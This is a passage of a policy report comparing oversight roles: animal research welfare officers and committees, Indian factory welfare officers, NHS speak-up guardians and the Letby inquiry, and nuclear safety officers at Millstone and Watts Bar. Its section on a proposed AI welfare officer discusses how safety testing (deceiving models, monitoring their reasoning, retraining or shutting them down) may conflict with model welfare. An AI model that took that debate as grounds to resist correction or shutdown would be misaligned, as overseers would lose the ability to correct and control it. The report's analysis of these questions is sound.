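Britain's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 requires licensed laboratories to have a named animal care and welfare officer, often a senior animal technician, who oversees the animals' daily care. An officer who is worried about an animal's condition must alert the scientist in charge of it. If the officer can't reach the scientist, they must make sure the animal is cared for or, if necessary, humanely killed.

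A laboratory's animal welfare officer can act for a single animal in an emergency but cannot veto an experiment. The officer also sits on the laboratory's ethical review body, which advises on proposals, but the Home Office decides whether to license a project. Home Office inspectors can order a laboratory to kill an animal that is suffering excessively. The system resembles European data protection, where an internal officer advises the organisation but the power to refuse lies with an outside regulator.

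In the United States, regulations under the Animal Welfare Act require a research institution to have its own animal care and use committee. The committee must include a veterinarian and at least one person with no other connection to the institution. Scientists can't begin an experiment covered by the act until the committee approves it. The institution's officials may reject a project the committee has approved, but they may not approve one it has refused.

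A similar sentence in Anthropic's framework would settle whether the chief executive can override the Responsible Scaling Officer, but it would not make the officer fully independent. The institution's chief executive appoints the American committee's members and could presumably choose more agreeable ones next time.

The committee can also suspend an experiment that departs from what it approved, by majority vote at a meeting with a quorum. A senior official must then review the reasons with the committee, take corrective action and report that action to the US Department of Agriculture and any federal agency that funds the work. Calling a meeting takes time, so the regulations also require institutions to give the attending veterinarian enough authority to ensure that animals get proper care.

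The committee must also inspect the animal facilities at least every six months. If it finds a serious defect, such as a ventilation failure that threatens the animals' health, its report must include a plan and dates for correcting it. If the institution misses the deadline and the defect remains, the committee must report this to the Department of Agriculture, through the senior official, within 15 business days. None of the safety frameworks discussed earlier requires an internal committee to set deadlines for correcting problems and report missed ones to a regulator.

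The Animal Welfare Act excludes mice and rats bred for research, which make up most laboratory animals. A separate policy extends committee review to them at institutions that receive money from the US Public Health Service.

### How often committees refuse

Critics say American committees seldom reject proposals. Defenders reply that counting rejections is misleading, because committees usually send a proposal back with questions and the scientist changes it before the final vote. The scientist might add a painkiller, use fewer animals or agree to end the experiment earlier.

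National figures can't settle this, because the annual reports that institutions send to the Department of Agriculture cover how many animals they used and how much pain was involved, but not how many proposals their committees refused or changed. Even with those counts, it would be hard to tell how much a committee affected the treatment of animals. Suppose a committee receives 100 proposals, approves 60 as written and 38 after changes, and refuses two. Its refusal rate is 2%, but it changed 19 times as many proposals as it refused. If 30 of those changes only corrected a form, though, the committee affected the treatment of animals in at most ten cases.

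Scott Plous and Harold Herzog tested the committees' judgement in *Reliability of Protocol Reviews for Animal Research* (2001). Fifty American committees supplied 150 proposals they had recently reviewed, and a second committee then reviewed each one without knowing the first decision. The two committees agreed no more often than chance would predict. This suggests that the outcome depends heavily on who is on the committee, and a power to refuse proposals protects animals less if its use is close to arbitrary. The study doesn't show that committees are too lenient.

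Membership may be part of the explanation. In 2012 Lawrence Hansen, Justin Goodman and Alka Chandna found that animal researchers dominated the committees at leading American institutions. Goodman and Chandna worked for PETA, which campaigns against animal experiments, but committee membership is a matter of fact. Members who understand the science can spot an unnecessary procedure that a layperson would miss, but they also know that the same committee will review their own proposals. In 2014 the Department of Agriculture's inspector general found that some committees were not adequately approving, monitoring or reporting on experiments, so committees with strong legal powers did not always use them.

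### India's factory welfare officers

Unlike animals, factory workers can in principle speak for themselves. In 1931 a royal commission on labour in British India recommended that factories appoint labour officers, partly to weaken the jobbers, foremen who controlled hiring and often took bribes for jobs. After independence, the Factories Act 1948 required factories that ordinarily employed 500 or more workers to have a welfare officer, and let the states define the officer's duties.

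State rules gave the officers a broad and rather awkward job. They had to bring workers' grievances to management and press for a quick remedy, advise management on its legal duties towards workers, and watch over facilities such as canteens and crèches. They also had to explain management's policies to workers and use persuasion to prevent disputes. They could ask management to fix a problem, such as a broken fan, but had no general power to order the repair.

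A long-standing complaint about welfare officers is that the employer pays them to mediate between itself and its workers. A worker whose supervisor has withheld overtime pay may reasonably wonder whose side the officer is on, especially if the officer spent the previous week persuading colleagues not to strike. Many companies also made the post part of the personnel department, which handles hiring and discipline. India's National Commission on Labour warned in 1969 against using welfare officers to handle disputes on management's behalf. Some Indian states' rules bar officers from dealing with disciplinary cases against workers or appearing for management against a worker in court.

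Some states also protected the officers' jobs. Under Punjab's rules, a dismissed welfare officer could appeal to the state government. One officer, P. N. Sharma, appealed after losing his post at Associated Cement Companies, and the government ordered the company to reinstate him. The company challenged the decision, and in 1965 India's Supreme Court held that the government acts as a tribunal when it hears such an appeal. This right helps protect officers who annoy their managers, but it doesn't make managers fix the problems officers report.

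India's new code on occupational safety, one of four labour codes that took effect on 21 November 2025, requires a welfare officer in factories, mines and plantations with at least 250 workers. A factory with 300 workers must now have one for the first time. The code leaves the officer's duties and conditions of service to government rules. The change could therefore create many more officers without giving them more power or more independence from the employer.

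The code on industrial relations may matter more to workers. Establishments with 20 or more workers must have a grievance committee with equal numbers of worker and management representatives. A decision requires a majority that includes more than half of the workers' representatives, so management can't decide a case alone. Dissatisfied workers can take their grievance to a government conciliation officer. Indian law provided for grievance committees before the codes, but they address the old complaint about welfare officers better than an officer can, because the workers' representatives don't have to represent both sides.

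### The proposal for AI systems

Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues extended the idea of a welfare officer to AI in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024). They argued that there was a realistic possibility that AI systems would be conscious or able to suffer in the near future, though they didn't claim that any existing system was. They thought companies should prepare because mistakes in either direction would be harmful. If a company ignores a system that can suffer, it may cause harm on an enormous scale, since it can run millions of copies. It may also waste money and attention that people or animals need by protecting a system with no inner life.

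"Taking AI Welfare Seriously" recommended that AI companies acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and other morally important features, and prepare policies for treating them appropriately. As a first step, each company would appoint an AI welfare officer to lead this work. The officer would have access to information about the systems and would contribute to the company's decisions, but would not make them alone. The role is closer to that of a laboratory animal welfare officer in Britain than to that of an American animal research committee, and it carries much less power than the veto some people want safety managers to have.

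Anthropic has gone further than most developers. In 2024 it hired Kyle Fish, who co-wrote the report, to work on AI welfare, and in April 2025 it announced a research programme on the subject. The next month it published a welfare assessment of its Claude Opus 4 model, which covered the model's apparent task preferences. That August it let some Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, and in November it promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Anthropic said it was deeply uncertain whether its models have any moral status.

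These measures cost much less than delaying a product, so they are weak evidence of how much influence a welfare officer would have in a serious conflict. None of the announcements gave Fish the authority to stop a training run or withhold approval for a release.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, objects to the whole approach. In an August 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, he called work on model welfare "both premature, and frankly dangerous". He saw no evidence that current systems were conscious, but he expected that companies would be able to build systems that convincingly seemed conscious. He predicted that people would then become attached to them, some would develop delusions, and campaigns for AI rights would distract from the needs of humans and animals. He wanted companies to avoid building systems that appear conscious.

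Part of this objection would apply even if AI systems could suffer. Appointing a welfare officer may persuade customers that a company's chatbot has feelings, whatever the officer concludes, and the company might welcome customers who are too attached to leave. Supporters can reply that somebody has to investigate whether AI systems can suffer before anyone can answer that question. They can add that an officer could also advise against designs that make a system seem conscious without good reason, and Suleyman might well agree with that advice.

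An AI welfare officer would also have trouble meeting the test of verification. A slaughterhouse officer can look for rhythmic breathing or eye reflexes to check whether an animal is still conscious after stunning. Researchers have no accepted equivalent for AI. A model may write that it is distressed because it learned from human writing about distress, or deny having feelings because its developer trained it to. The officer could confirm that a company had carried out a measure, such as letting a model leave a conversation, but not that the measure had helped the model.

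The officer's recommendations could also conflict with safety work. Safety testers deceive models to see how they behave, monitor their reasoning, and retrain or shut down those that misbehave. Long, Sebo and Toni Sims argued in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025) that these practices would raise ethical questions if the systems had morally important interests, and that the tension between safety and welfare is moderately strong. If a company let its welfare officer suspend tests, as an American committee can suspend an experiment, it would need to decide in advance who settles disputes between the officer and the safety testers.

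## Speak-up guardians in English hospitals

England's National Health Service (NHS) offers the closest large test of the kind of ombudsperson some people want AI developers to appoint. More than 1,200 Freedom to Speak Up Guardians work in hospitals and other health organisations, according to the National Guardian's Office, which leads and trains them. Staff can bring a guardian any concern that affects their ability to do their job, and the guardian tries to get management to respond. National figures on these cases go back nine years but don't include how many of the problems were fixed.

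### How the role began

In the late 2000s, investigators found that patients at Stafford Hospital had gone without water, pain relief or clean bedding. The hospital belonged to Mid Staffordshire, an NHS trust (a public body that runs one or more hospitals). Some staff had tried to warn managers. Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department, reported that senior nurses were telling colleagues to falsify waiting times, and co-workers threatened her for it. *Witness Statement of Helene Donnelly* (2024) describes her later work helping health organisations run speak-up services.

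Robert Francis, the barrister who led the public inquiry into Mid Staffordshire, later reviewed how the NHS treated staff who raised concerns. His Freedom to Speak Up review of February 2015 recommended a guardian in every NHS organisation and a national officer to support them. NHS contracts have required trusts to have a guardian since October 2016.

Each trust appoints and pays its own guardian, who is usually an employee, although some trusts hire an outside company. The guardian therefore depends for pay and working hours on an organisation whose managers they may have to challenge. National guidance favours open recruitment, because staff may not trust someone the chief executive picked privately. The National Guardian's Office has no legal powers of its own. It is a non-statutory part of the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and social care in England. The commission appoints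 the National Guardian, according to evidence read to the Thirlwall Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry into events at the Countess of Chester Hospital.

### What happens to a concern

Suppose a nurse on a children's ward notices that the night shift is often one nurse short and that two children have received their medicine late. The ward manager has told her to be patient, so she goes to the guardian. The guardian thanks her, asks whether she wants her name kept confidential, and takes the concern to someone who can deal with it, perhaps the head of nursing for children's services.

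The head of nursing decides whether to investigate and what to change. The guardian presses for a reply, passes it on to the nurse and asks whether she would speak up again. If no reply comes, the guardian can go to the chief executive or to the non-executive director responsible for speaking up. Guardians also report to the board, usually twice a year, on the number of cases and any patterns. Directors should hear about an urgent danger sooner, but the shortage on one ward could easily appear in the board report only as part of a total for staffing concerns.

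Guardians can receive concerns, give advice, and escalate within the trust. They can also alert the Care Quality Commission or help a worker do so. Under the guidance, they should leave investigations to others to stay impartial. They cannot order the head of nursing to add a nurse, suspend a colleague or close a ward. The National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) describes them as helping to "secure appropriate and timely responses" and ensuring that people receive feedback. Of the four tests for a resolved problem, guardians can ensure only that the person who raised it gets an answer.

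Unlike the ombudspersons described earlier, who often keep their conversations off the record, guardians log each case. They are also expected to send the Office figures every quarter, without names, according to its page *Speaking up data*.

### Nine years of figures

The National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026) covers every year since 2017–18. The last column gives the share of workers who said, when asked after their case, that they would speak up again.

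| Year | Cases | Anonymous | Patient safety or quality | Reported detriment | Would speak up again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | 7,087 | 17.7% | 32.0% | 5.1% | No figure |
| 2019–20 | 16,199 | 12.6% | 23.0% | 3.4% | 85.3% |
| 2021–22 | 20,362 | 10.4% | 18.8% | 4.2% | 85.3% |
| 2023–24 | 32,167 | 9.5% | 18.7% | 4.0% | 79.8% |
| 2024–25 | 38,158 | 11.6% | 17.8% | 2.9% | 79.6% |
| 2025–26 | 37,770 | 12.4% | 17.5% | 2.9% | 75.9% |

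Cases rose more than fivefold before levelling off in the last year. The share of cases about patient safety nearly halved, but their number almost tripled, from 2,266 to 6,618. Guardians now hear much more about how colleagues treat one another. In 2025–26, 41.3% of cases involved inappropriate attitudes or behaviour and 40.7% involved workers' own safety or wellbeing. These categories overlap, and an exhausted or frightened nurse may well endanger patients too.

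Some trends come from changes in the form. The share of cases about bullying or harassment fell from 31.8% to 21.8% in 2022–23, when a separate category for inappropriate attitudes first appeared in the figures. Guardians probably began to record some milder cases under the new category.

Anonymous cases fell to 9.4% of the total in 2022–23, which the Office presented as good news, but they have since risen. More staff may be afraid to give their names, or trusts may have made anonymous reporting easier. Anonymity makes it harder for guardians to ask follow-up questions and report back.

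The NHS uses the term "detriment" for what this report calls retaliation, and the figures cover cases in which workers believed they had suffered it. The share has fallen since 2017–18, but the number of cases has tripled to 1,104. The true number could be higher, because a doctor who loses a promotion a year after raising a concern may not connect the two events, and someone who has already suffered for speaking up has little reason to return to the same trust's guardian.

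The feedback needs the most caution, because guardians received only 10,387 responses in 2025–26, equal to a little over a quarter of that year's cases, and people with a bad experience may have been less likely to reply. The share of respondents who said they would speak up again has fallen since 2021–22, but the share answering "no" hardly changed and was 2.8% in 2025–26. The share answering "I don't know" rose from 6.2% to 14.3%, possibly because some people were still waiting to see what came of their concern.

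### Why the number of cases rose

A rising number of reports to guardians can mean that staff trust them more, that hospitals have more problems, or both. Suppose a hospital has 100 serious problems in a year and staff report 10 of them to the guardian. If the guardian receives 20 reports the next year, the hospital may have become more open, with staff reporting 20 of 100 problems, or more dangerous, with staff reporting 20 of 200.

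The number of guardians in England also grew, from nearly 600 in 2019–20, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Record numbers of HCWs speak up about safety concerns*, to more than 1,000 by July 2023, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Highest numbers of speaking up cases raised with Freedom to Speak Up* (2023). With about 1,200 guardians, the 2025–26 total is roughly 31 cases each, compared with 27 in 2019–20. On this rough calculation, most of the growth in cases since 2019–20 came with the extra guardians. This benefits staff who previously had nobody to approach, but it doesn't show that staff who already had a guardian came to trust the role more.

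The NHS Staff Survey also covers staff who have never met a guardian. In the 2024 survey, about 62% of staff felt safe speaking up about anything that concerned them, but only about half were confident that their organisation would address the concern. The Office acknowledged in its August 2025 announcement, *Speaking up annual data report published*, that this confidence was declining. The survey's combined score for speaking up then fell to a five-year low in 2025, according to Mondaq's *The Thirlwall Report*, a law firm's summary of the inquiry's findings.

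The number of cases nearly doubled in the four years to 2025–26. If growing trust were the main reason, confidence in employers would probably have risen too, although staff may trust the guardian more while trusting their managers less. Someone who has given up on a manager has a good reason to try the guardian. Most staff do not use a guardian in a given year. The NHS in England employs about 1.5 million people, so 38,000 cases is fewer than three for every 100 staff.

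The national figures on guardians' cases don't record how many concerns investigators substantiated or how many problems managers fixed, so nobody can calculate a remediation rate. A worker's willingness to speak up again doesn't show that the problem was fixed either. Someone who reported a night shift that was one nurse short might speak up again because the guardian was kind and kept in touch, even if the shift is still short.

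### Too little time and several versions of the job

The most thorough study of the role is *Implementation of 'Freedom to Speak Up Guardians' in NHS Acute and Mental Health Trusts in England* (2022), by Aled Jones and colleagues. The National Institute for Health and Care Research funded it with public money. The researchers reviewed international studies of speaking up at work, interviewed 87 guardians by telephone, and then studied six trusts by observing guardians and interviewing the people they dealt with.

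Jones and colleagues found that trusts had set up the role so differently that "guardian" covered several different jobs. Some guardians had most of the week for the work, while others fitted it around another post. They concluded that comparing guardians' effectiveness makes little sense without allowing for these differences. This is another reason to be careful with national totals.

Lack of time was the most damaging problem, because it slowed guardians' responses to concerns and left them little opportunity to look for patterns across cases. A guardian who has eight hours a week for 45 weeks a year and receives 60 cases in that time can spend six hours on each. Those six hours have to cover meeting the worker, following up with managers and checking for retaliation afterwards, which leaves no time for training or writing to the board.

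Guardians could also be isolated, because they often worked alone and could not discuss confidential cases with colleagues. Some guardians and other staff were unsure what the job covered, especially when a complaint about bullying could equally have gone to human resources. This uncertainty makes it easy for a manager to say that a concern belongs to another department.

The researchers cautioned that their interviewees may have been unusually favourable to the role or given socially acceptable answers. The study examined how trusts implemented the role and did not count how many problems were fixed. More trusts have since appointed full-time guardians, according to the Office, but the Thirlwall Inquiry found in 2026 that many guardians lacked enough protected time.

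### The Countess of Chester Hospital

The guardian scheme did not yet exist when doctors at the Countess of Chester Hospital, in north-west England, came to suspect the nurse Lucy Letby of harming babies. Juries later convicted her of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others in 2015 and 2016. The inquiry into the hospital's response, led by Lady Justice Thirlwall, a senior judge, published its final report on 15 September 2026.

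Consultants, the hospital's senior doctors, began to suspect Letby in earnest after a baby died in October 2015. In June 2016 two brothers from a set of triplets died on consecutive days. Stephen Brearey, the unit's lead consultant, has testified that he then asked the manager on call to keep Letby off the ward and that the manager refused. The hospital moved Letby to office work that July.

The hospital did not call in the police until May 2017. LBC's *Three babies murdered by Lucy Letby could have been saved* reports that executives instead commissioned a series of reviews, none of which addressed whether someone was deliberately harming babies. Letby meanwhile brought a formal grievance. As part of that process, the hospital investigated clinicians who had raised concerns, and it told three consultants to apologise to her, according to Channel 4 News' *How Lucy Letby’s hospital could have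 prevented some baby deaths*.

Hospital staff failed to record some babies' sudden deteriorations and graded some deaths as less serious than they were, according to Mondaq's summary, *Thirlwall Inquiry Report*. The rise in deaths did not appear on the hospital's risk register until July 2016, a year after the problem had become apparent, and the entry scored the risk to the hospital's reputation above the risk to patients. The board did not routinely receive information about deaths on the unit. The hospital had a Speak Out Safely policy, which one witness told the Thirlwall Inquiry "says all the right things", but managers did not use it properly.

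Managers repeatedly objected that the consultants had no evidence, since Letby's working hours or her care of the sickest babies might explain her presence. Their worry had some basis, because an accusation of murder could ruin an innocent nurse. Thirlwall answers that protecting patients doesn't require proof. Mondaq's *Learnings For Local Government From The Thirlwall Inquiry* reports that the trust's executive lead for safeguarding (protecting children and vulnerable people from harm) later accepted that managers should have involved the police instead of waiting for further incidents. So the hospital already had a named executive with a formal duty to protect the babies. Ian Harvey, the medical director, told the Thirlwall Inquiry that the breakdown in communication with the paediatricians was among the greatest regrets of his career.

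A guardian might not have changed much, because these doctors were senior and had already taken their concerns to executives. Guardians help most when the right manager hasn't heard about a problem or when a worker is too junior to be taken seriously. A determined guardian could have gone to a director outside management, or to the police, and could have objected when the hospital investigated the doctors. But guardians have no stop authority, so one could not have ordered Letby off the ward on the night in June when Brearey wanted her removed.

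The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 45* recommends a one-page protocol for suspicions that a health worker has deliberately harmed a patient. Managers would have to act immediately on any suspicion raised in good faith, whether or not they believed it. They could decline only if the suspicion was obviously irrational or malicious, and would have to record that judgement. Moving the suspected person away from patients would be a likely early step. The inquiry also recommends that NHS England, which runs the health service nationally, issue the protocol by 31 March 2027, and that every hospital employment contract require staff to follow it.

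This would give a junior nurse's warning far more force than a guardian who can only advise could give it. The rule suits rare and extreme dangers, but if it applied to every complaint, managers would be moving staff each week over rumours and personal quarrels.

Thirlwall concluded that earlier action could have prevented three deaths and seven attacks. That conclusion depends on Letby's guilt, which the inquiry did not re-examine. Letby maintains her innocence, several medical experts dispute the convictions, and the Criminal Cases Review Commission is considering her case. Her barrister, Mark McDonald, says the inquiry "proceeded on the wrong premise". The finding that managers should have acted on the consultants' suspicion would stand even if the suspicion was mistaken, because nobody in 2016 could have known whether it was correct. Police arrested three senior managers in 2025 on suspicion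 of gross negligence manslaughter, and they remain under investigation, according to Axadle's *Inquiry finds some of Letby’s murders could have been prevented*.

### The decision to close the National Guardian's Office

In July 2025 Penny Dash, the chair of NHS England, published a government-commissioned review of the many bodies that deal with patient safety. Dash found that they overlapped and produced more recommendations than hospitals could act on, and wanted care providers to take more of the responsibility. Dash also proposed closing the National Guardian's Office in March 2026, though guardians would stay in their posts.

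According to the *FTSU Annual Report 2025* (2025) from NHSBT, the national blood and transplant service, some of the Office's functions were to move to NHS England and others to local organisations. The Care Quality Commission would assess whether staff felt safe raising concerns and trusted their employer to act, and whether guardians had adequate resources and training.

The main objection to closing the Office is that guardians lose an independent body devoted to their role. If a chief executive cut a guardian's hours after an awkward board report, the guardian could previously turn to people who knew the job and did not work for the trust. NHS England is a less obvious source of help because it also presses hospitals on budgets and waiting times, and the government plans to merge it into the health department. Charlie Cassell, the Office's director of operations, responded to the planned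 closure by urging organisations to keep supporting their guardians, so that workers could speak up without fear of "detriment or futility".

The case for closing the Office is strengthened by how little it could ever do for a guardian in that position. It could review how a trust handled concerns and recommend improvements, but could not force the trust to make them. It told the Thirlwall Inquiry in March 2025 that, because of "limited resources and powers", it did not audit how guardians used its own tool for planning and reviewing their work. The Care Quality Commission can restrict a hospital's activities or prosecute it, so a guardian's complaint might have more effect there.

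But inspectors still have to discover the problem. The chapter list of the Thirlwall Inquiry's *The Report* shows that the commission inspected the Countess in February 2016. Consultants already had suspicions about Letby by then, and she stayed on the ward until the summer. Thirlwall now wants the commission to inspect departments without notice and test whether systems work instead of accepting a hospital's assurances.

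The closure of the National Guardian's Office ran later than Dash had proposed. The Office was still preparing to close in May 2026, when its *Annual Report 2025/26 laid before Parliament* (2026) announced its final annual report. Further case figures followed in June.

In September, Thirlwall recommended that the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about public services, take over the Office's functions instead, with greater powers to investigate whistleblowing complaints. Scotland already has a similar body, the Independent National Whistleblowing Office. According to the whistleblowing charity Protect, it sets standards and is the final recipient of concerns from the NHS. A Scottish nurse whose concern is not resolved within a hospital can therefore have it examined by an outside body.

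The government has promised a full response to the inquiry. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Government to act on Thirlwall patient safety recommendations* lists early measures, including a scheme to bar senior managers who fail in their responsibilities and a single tracker for recommendations from maternity and neonatal inquiries. Thirlwall found that the NHS never carried out most of the inquiry recommendations of the past three decades. The list does not include moving the guardians' national functions to the ombudsman.

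The ombudsman became the Public Service Ombudsman (2026) on 1 October, but said the complaints it investigates had not changed. If it receives the powers Thirlwall wants, it could find out why a trust ignored the nurse on the children's ward. It still could not order the trust to put another nurse on the night shift, because its recommendations are not legally binding.

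## Safety officers and employee concerns programmes in nuclear work

In the United States, a hospital that treats patients with radioactive material must have a radiation safety officer, who can halt a dangerous treatment. Nuclear power plants run employee concerns programmes, which mostly receive complaints and let staff report a problem without going through their managers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, writes the rules for both kinds of site, although in most states a state agency inspects the hospitals.

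### The radiation safety officer

NRC's *Authority and responsibilities for the radiation protection program* requires hospital managers to appoint a radiation safety officer, who agrees in writing to be responsible for radiation protection. The hospital must also put the officer's authority and duties in writing, and NRC's *Records of authority and responsibilities for radiation protection programs* requires it to keep the signed documents for as long as it holds its licence. The officer can delegate tasks to colleagues but not the authority.

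The hospital must give the officer enough authority, independence, time and resources to do four things:

- identify radiation safety problems;
- "initiate, recommend, or provide corrective actions";
- stop unsafe operations;
- verify that the corrections have been carried out.

These powers cover investigation, correction and verification, which are three of the four tests for a resolved problem. The fourth is telling the person who reported the problem what happened, and the rule does not require anyone to do this.

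Suppose a technician finds that the instrument for measuring doses of radioactive iodine reads 20% too low, so patients are getting more than their doctors prescribed. The officer can stop the treatments immediately, ask for a repair and test the instrument before anyone uses it again. The wording on corrections is fairly loose, so a hospital could argue that it only has to let the officer recommend a repair. But the officer can keep the treatments stopped until the instrument works, and so has little need for the power to order a repair.

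This authority is hard to ignore because the regulator can fine the hospital, or suspend or revoke the licence it needs to use the material. A head of department who restarts treatments against the officer's instructions therefore puts the whole department's work at risk. The NRC wants officers at companies that manufacture radioactive products to have similar "independent authority to stop operations", according to guidance quoted in the Health Physics Society's *What are the qualifications for a radiation safety officer (RSO)?*.

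The officer still works for the hospital, and the rule does not set a term of office or require the regulator to approve a dismissal. Hospitals with several kinds of treatment must also have a radiation safety committee that includes the officer, a nurse, a specialist from each kind of treatment and a manager who is neither a specialist nor the officer. An officer who objects to a treatment can at least do so in front of colleagues from other departments.

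Having a radiation safety officer and a committee did not protect patients at the Veterans Affairs hospital in Philadelphia, which treated prostate cancer by implanting radioactive seeds. The NRC found errors in 97 of the hospital's 116 procedures between 2002 and 2008. In many cases the prostate received too little radiation or nearby organs received too much. For about a year, a computer fault kept staff from checking doses after the implants, yet the treatments continued. In 2010 the NRC proposed a fine of $227,500, and its regional head blamed weak management oversight and a poor safety culture. The officer had the authority to stop the treatments, but such authority does little good if nobody checks the results or acts when checks are missed.

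### What the law requires of power plants

In The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021), Dan Stoddard, the chief nuclear officer of Dominion Energy, described how power plant workers can report problems. Staff log faulty equipment and procedures in a corrective action programme. Those who don't want to go through their managers can use the employee concerns programme, which he said every nuclear plant has, or go directly to the NRC.

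Federal law bans retaliation against workers who do any of these things, though they can still be disciplined for other reasons (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The regulation, 10 CFR 50.7, also requires plants to post a notice of workers' rights where staff will see it on their way to or from work. Congress strengthened the underlying statute in the 1990s. According to the NRC, the amended law covers workers who take a concern only to their employer, and those who refuse to do something unlawful after pointing out why it is unlawful. It gives them 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, up from 30.

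Plants also have a binding duty to find and correct faults that could affect safety equipment. California's SB 53 places no comparable duty on AI developers to correct problems their staff report.

The NRC expects plants to have a concerns programme but does not require one. In a 1996 policy statement, it asked them to create a "safety-conscious work environment", in which staff raise concerns without fear and managers review them promptly, resolve them and report back. The NRC can fine a plant for dismissing an engineer who reported a cracked pipe, or for leaving the pipe cracked, but it has a much weaker legal basis for a fine if the engineer saw the crack and was too frightened to report it.

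### Millstone's shutdown

Northeast Utilities knew that the employee concerns programme at Millstone, its three-reactor nuclear plant in Connecticut, was failing. A company review in January 1996 found the programme ineffective, as other reviews had since 1991. Managers left problems unresolved and tended to punish the people who reported them. Many workers went instead to the NRC, which received an average of 42 allegations a year about the plant. The NRC did not always answer them quickly, according to a council that advised the State of Connecticut.

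By the end of March 1996, all three Millstone reactors were shut. One had closed for routine refuelling, and the company had closed the other two because safety equipment might not work. In June the NRC put Millstone in a category of plants that need the commissioners' authorisation to restart. In August it ordered an independent check of the plant's design and the company's technical corrections.

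A second order, NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company* (1996), dealt with the staff's concerns that October. Before any reactor could restart, the company had to take these steps:

1. Write a plan for resolving staff concerns and preventing retaliation, and begin to carry it out within 60 days.
2. Hire an outside overseer, approved by the NRC, whose members had never been involved in the work they would examine.
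3. Give the overseer's staff free access to the site.
4. Respond to every recommendation the overseer made.

The overseer had to send its findings to the NRC and the company at the same time, so managers could not soften them first. Its work would end only when the NRC was satisfied that the company had corrected the underlying problems.

Northeast Utilities chose Little Harbor Consultants. The contract barred the firm from working for the company for a year after the order ended, which removed one reason for it to report favourably. The company also increased the concerns programme's staff from three or four people to about 25. It set up a panel of employees to oversee the programme, and the plant could not restart without the panel's agreement.

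New senior managers had arrived by late 1996, but the trouble continued. In the summer of 1997 the company took action against two contractors who worked on valves, then decided it had been wrong and reversed the action. Little Harbor investigated the case as possible retaliation. The company responded by creating a board of senior managers to review reprimands, suspensions and dismissals before they took effect.

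### How the regulator judged the recovery

Callan (1998), then the NRC's most senior staff official, set out the evidence for the commissioners in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*. The company had to show that employees were willing to raise concerns, that managers resolved them, that the concerns programme dealt with any that managers had not resolved, and that managers corrected the problem in parts of the plant where people were afraid to speak.

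Little Harbor graded the company against these criteria on a colour scale from red to green. It interviewed 239 workers in the summer of 1997 and 298 in February 1998. By April 1998, 88% of the programme users it contacted said they would use the programme again.

Millstone's staff reported 96 concerns to the company in 1996 and 199 in 1997. Investigators substantiated 53 of the 1996 concerns and 109 of the 1997 concerns, about 55% in both years. The steady share makes this better evidence of growing trust than the rising number of cases in English hospitals, because the share would probably have fallen if staff had merely begun to report trivial matters. But staff still took concerns outside the company. The NRC received 74 allegations about Millstone in 1997, more than about any other nuclear plant.

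The company called a case "resolved" once someone had approved a plan for the correction, and "closed" only once the correction was complete. This standard for closing cases was stricter than ordinary administrative closure. NRC evaluators read 18 case files and confirmed in two of them that the company had made the correction it described. They also found a case that the company had closed too early.

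Two confirmed corrections are not many, and other measures were weaker than they looked. The number of work groups the company listed as having problems fell from 33 to nine, but the company had also stopped listing problems it caught early. Little Harbor had made 111 recommendations. It fully accepted the company's responses to 43 and accepted another 24 subject to monitoring. Forty responses needed further evaluation, and the company had not yet answered the last four. The NRC's staff nevertheless judged the programme good enough for a restart.

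The commissioners authorised one reactor, Unit 3, to restart in June 1998, more than two years after it had shut down, and Little Harbor continued its oversight. The NRC's staff reported in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company* (Travers, 1999) that the company had kept up its performance for seven months with little help from Little Harbor, and that allegations to the NRC had recently fallen. They recommended ending the oversight, although they still saw "some fragility" in the programmes. One of the commissioners agreed that the improvement had lasted (Diaz, 1999, *Commissioner Diaz' Comments on SECY-99-010*).

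The NRC also fined the company a then-record $2.1 million for the plant's many safety problems. The shutdown cost far more. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the nuclear industry, reports in *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) that the repairs and lost revenue nearly bankrupted Northeast Utilities.

### Watts Bar's frightened operators

The Watts Bar plant belongs to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company. On 11 November 2015, staff coordinating the restart of one of its reactors wanted the control room to keep heating the reactor, although the usual system for drawing off excess water was not running. The operators had no training or written instructions for heating it that way. The water rose out of control in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, until the operators brought another system into use. The event did no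 actual harm.

Reactor operators hold personal licences from the NRC, and their procedures required them to stop when unsure. But NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2020) describes how senior managers at the site undermined this rule. Operators who wanted to stop or delay a step were expected to show their managers that it was unsafe or that procedures prohibited it. If they merely had doubts, they were expected to carry on.

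In March 2016 the NRC told TVA, in *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns*, that operators at Watts Bar feared retaliation if they raised safety concerns. The NRC had not found any serious safety violations at that point. Managers had received information about the problem through both the plant's concerns programme and its corrective action programme, but had not fully acted on it.

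TVA's inspector general, an internal watchdog with its own legal basis, hired consultants to find out why. They reviewed more than 400 interviews, and their report appears with the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Request for Final Action* (2017). Workers did not think the concerns programme was independent of senior managers, and three of the four programme staff interviewed said they didn't feel safe raising concerns themselves. TVA's quality assurance unit had not audited the programme at Watts Bar for three years. Between 2013 and mid-2016, the programme carried out 30 formal investigations of concerns at the first reactor, while people on site took 34 allegations to the NRC.

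The consultants also found that managers had interfered with internal investigations. One team concluded that a fire protection problem stemmed partly from the plant's safety culture, and managers had the phrase removed. Some reportedly worried that the NRC would not license Watts Bar's second reactor if it read about a safety culture problem. Needing a licence can therefore motivate managers to hide bad news, even though it also gives them a reason to obey a safety officer.

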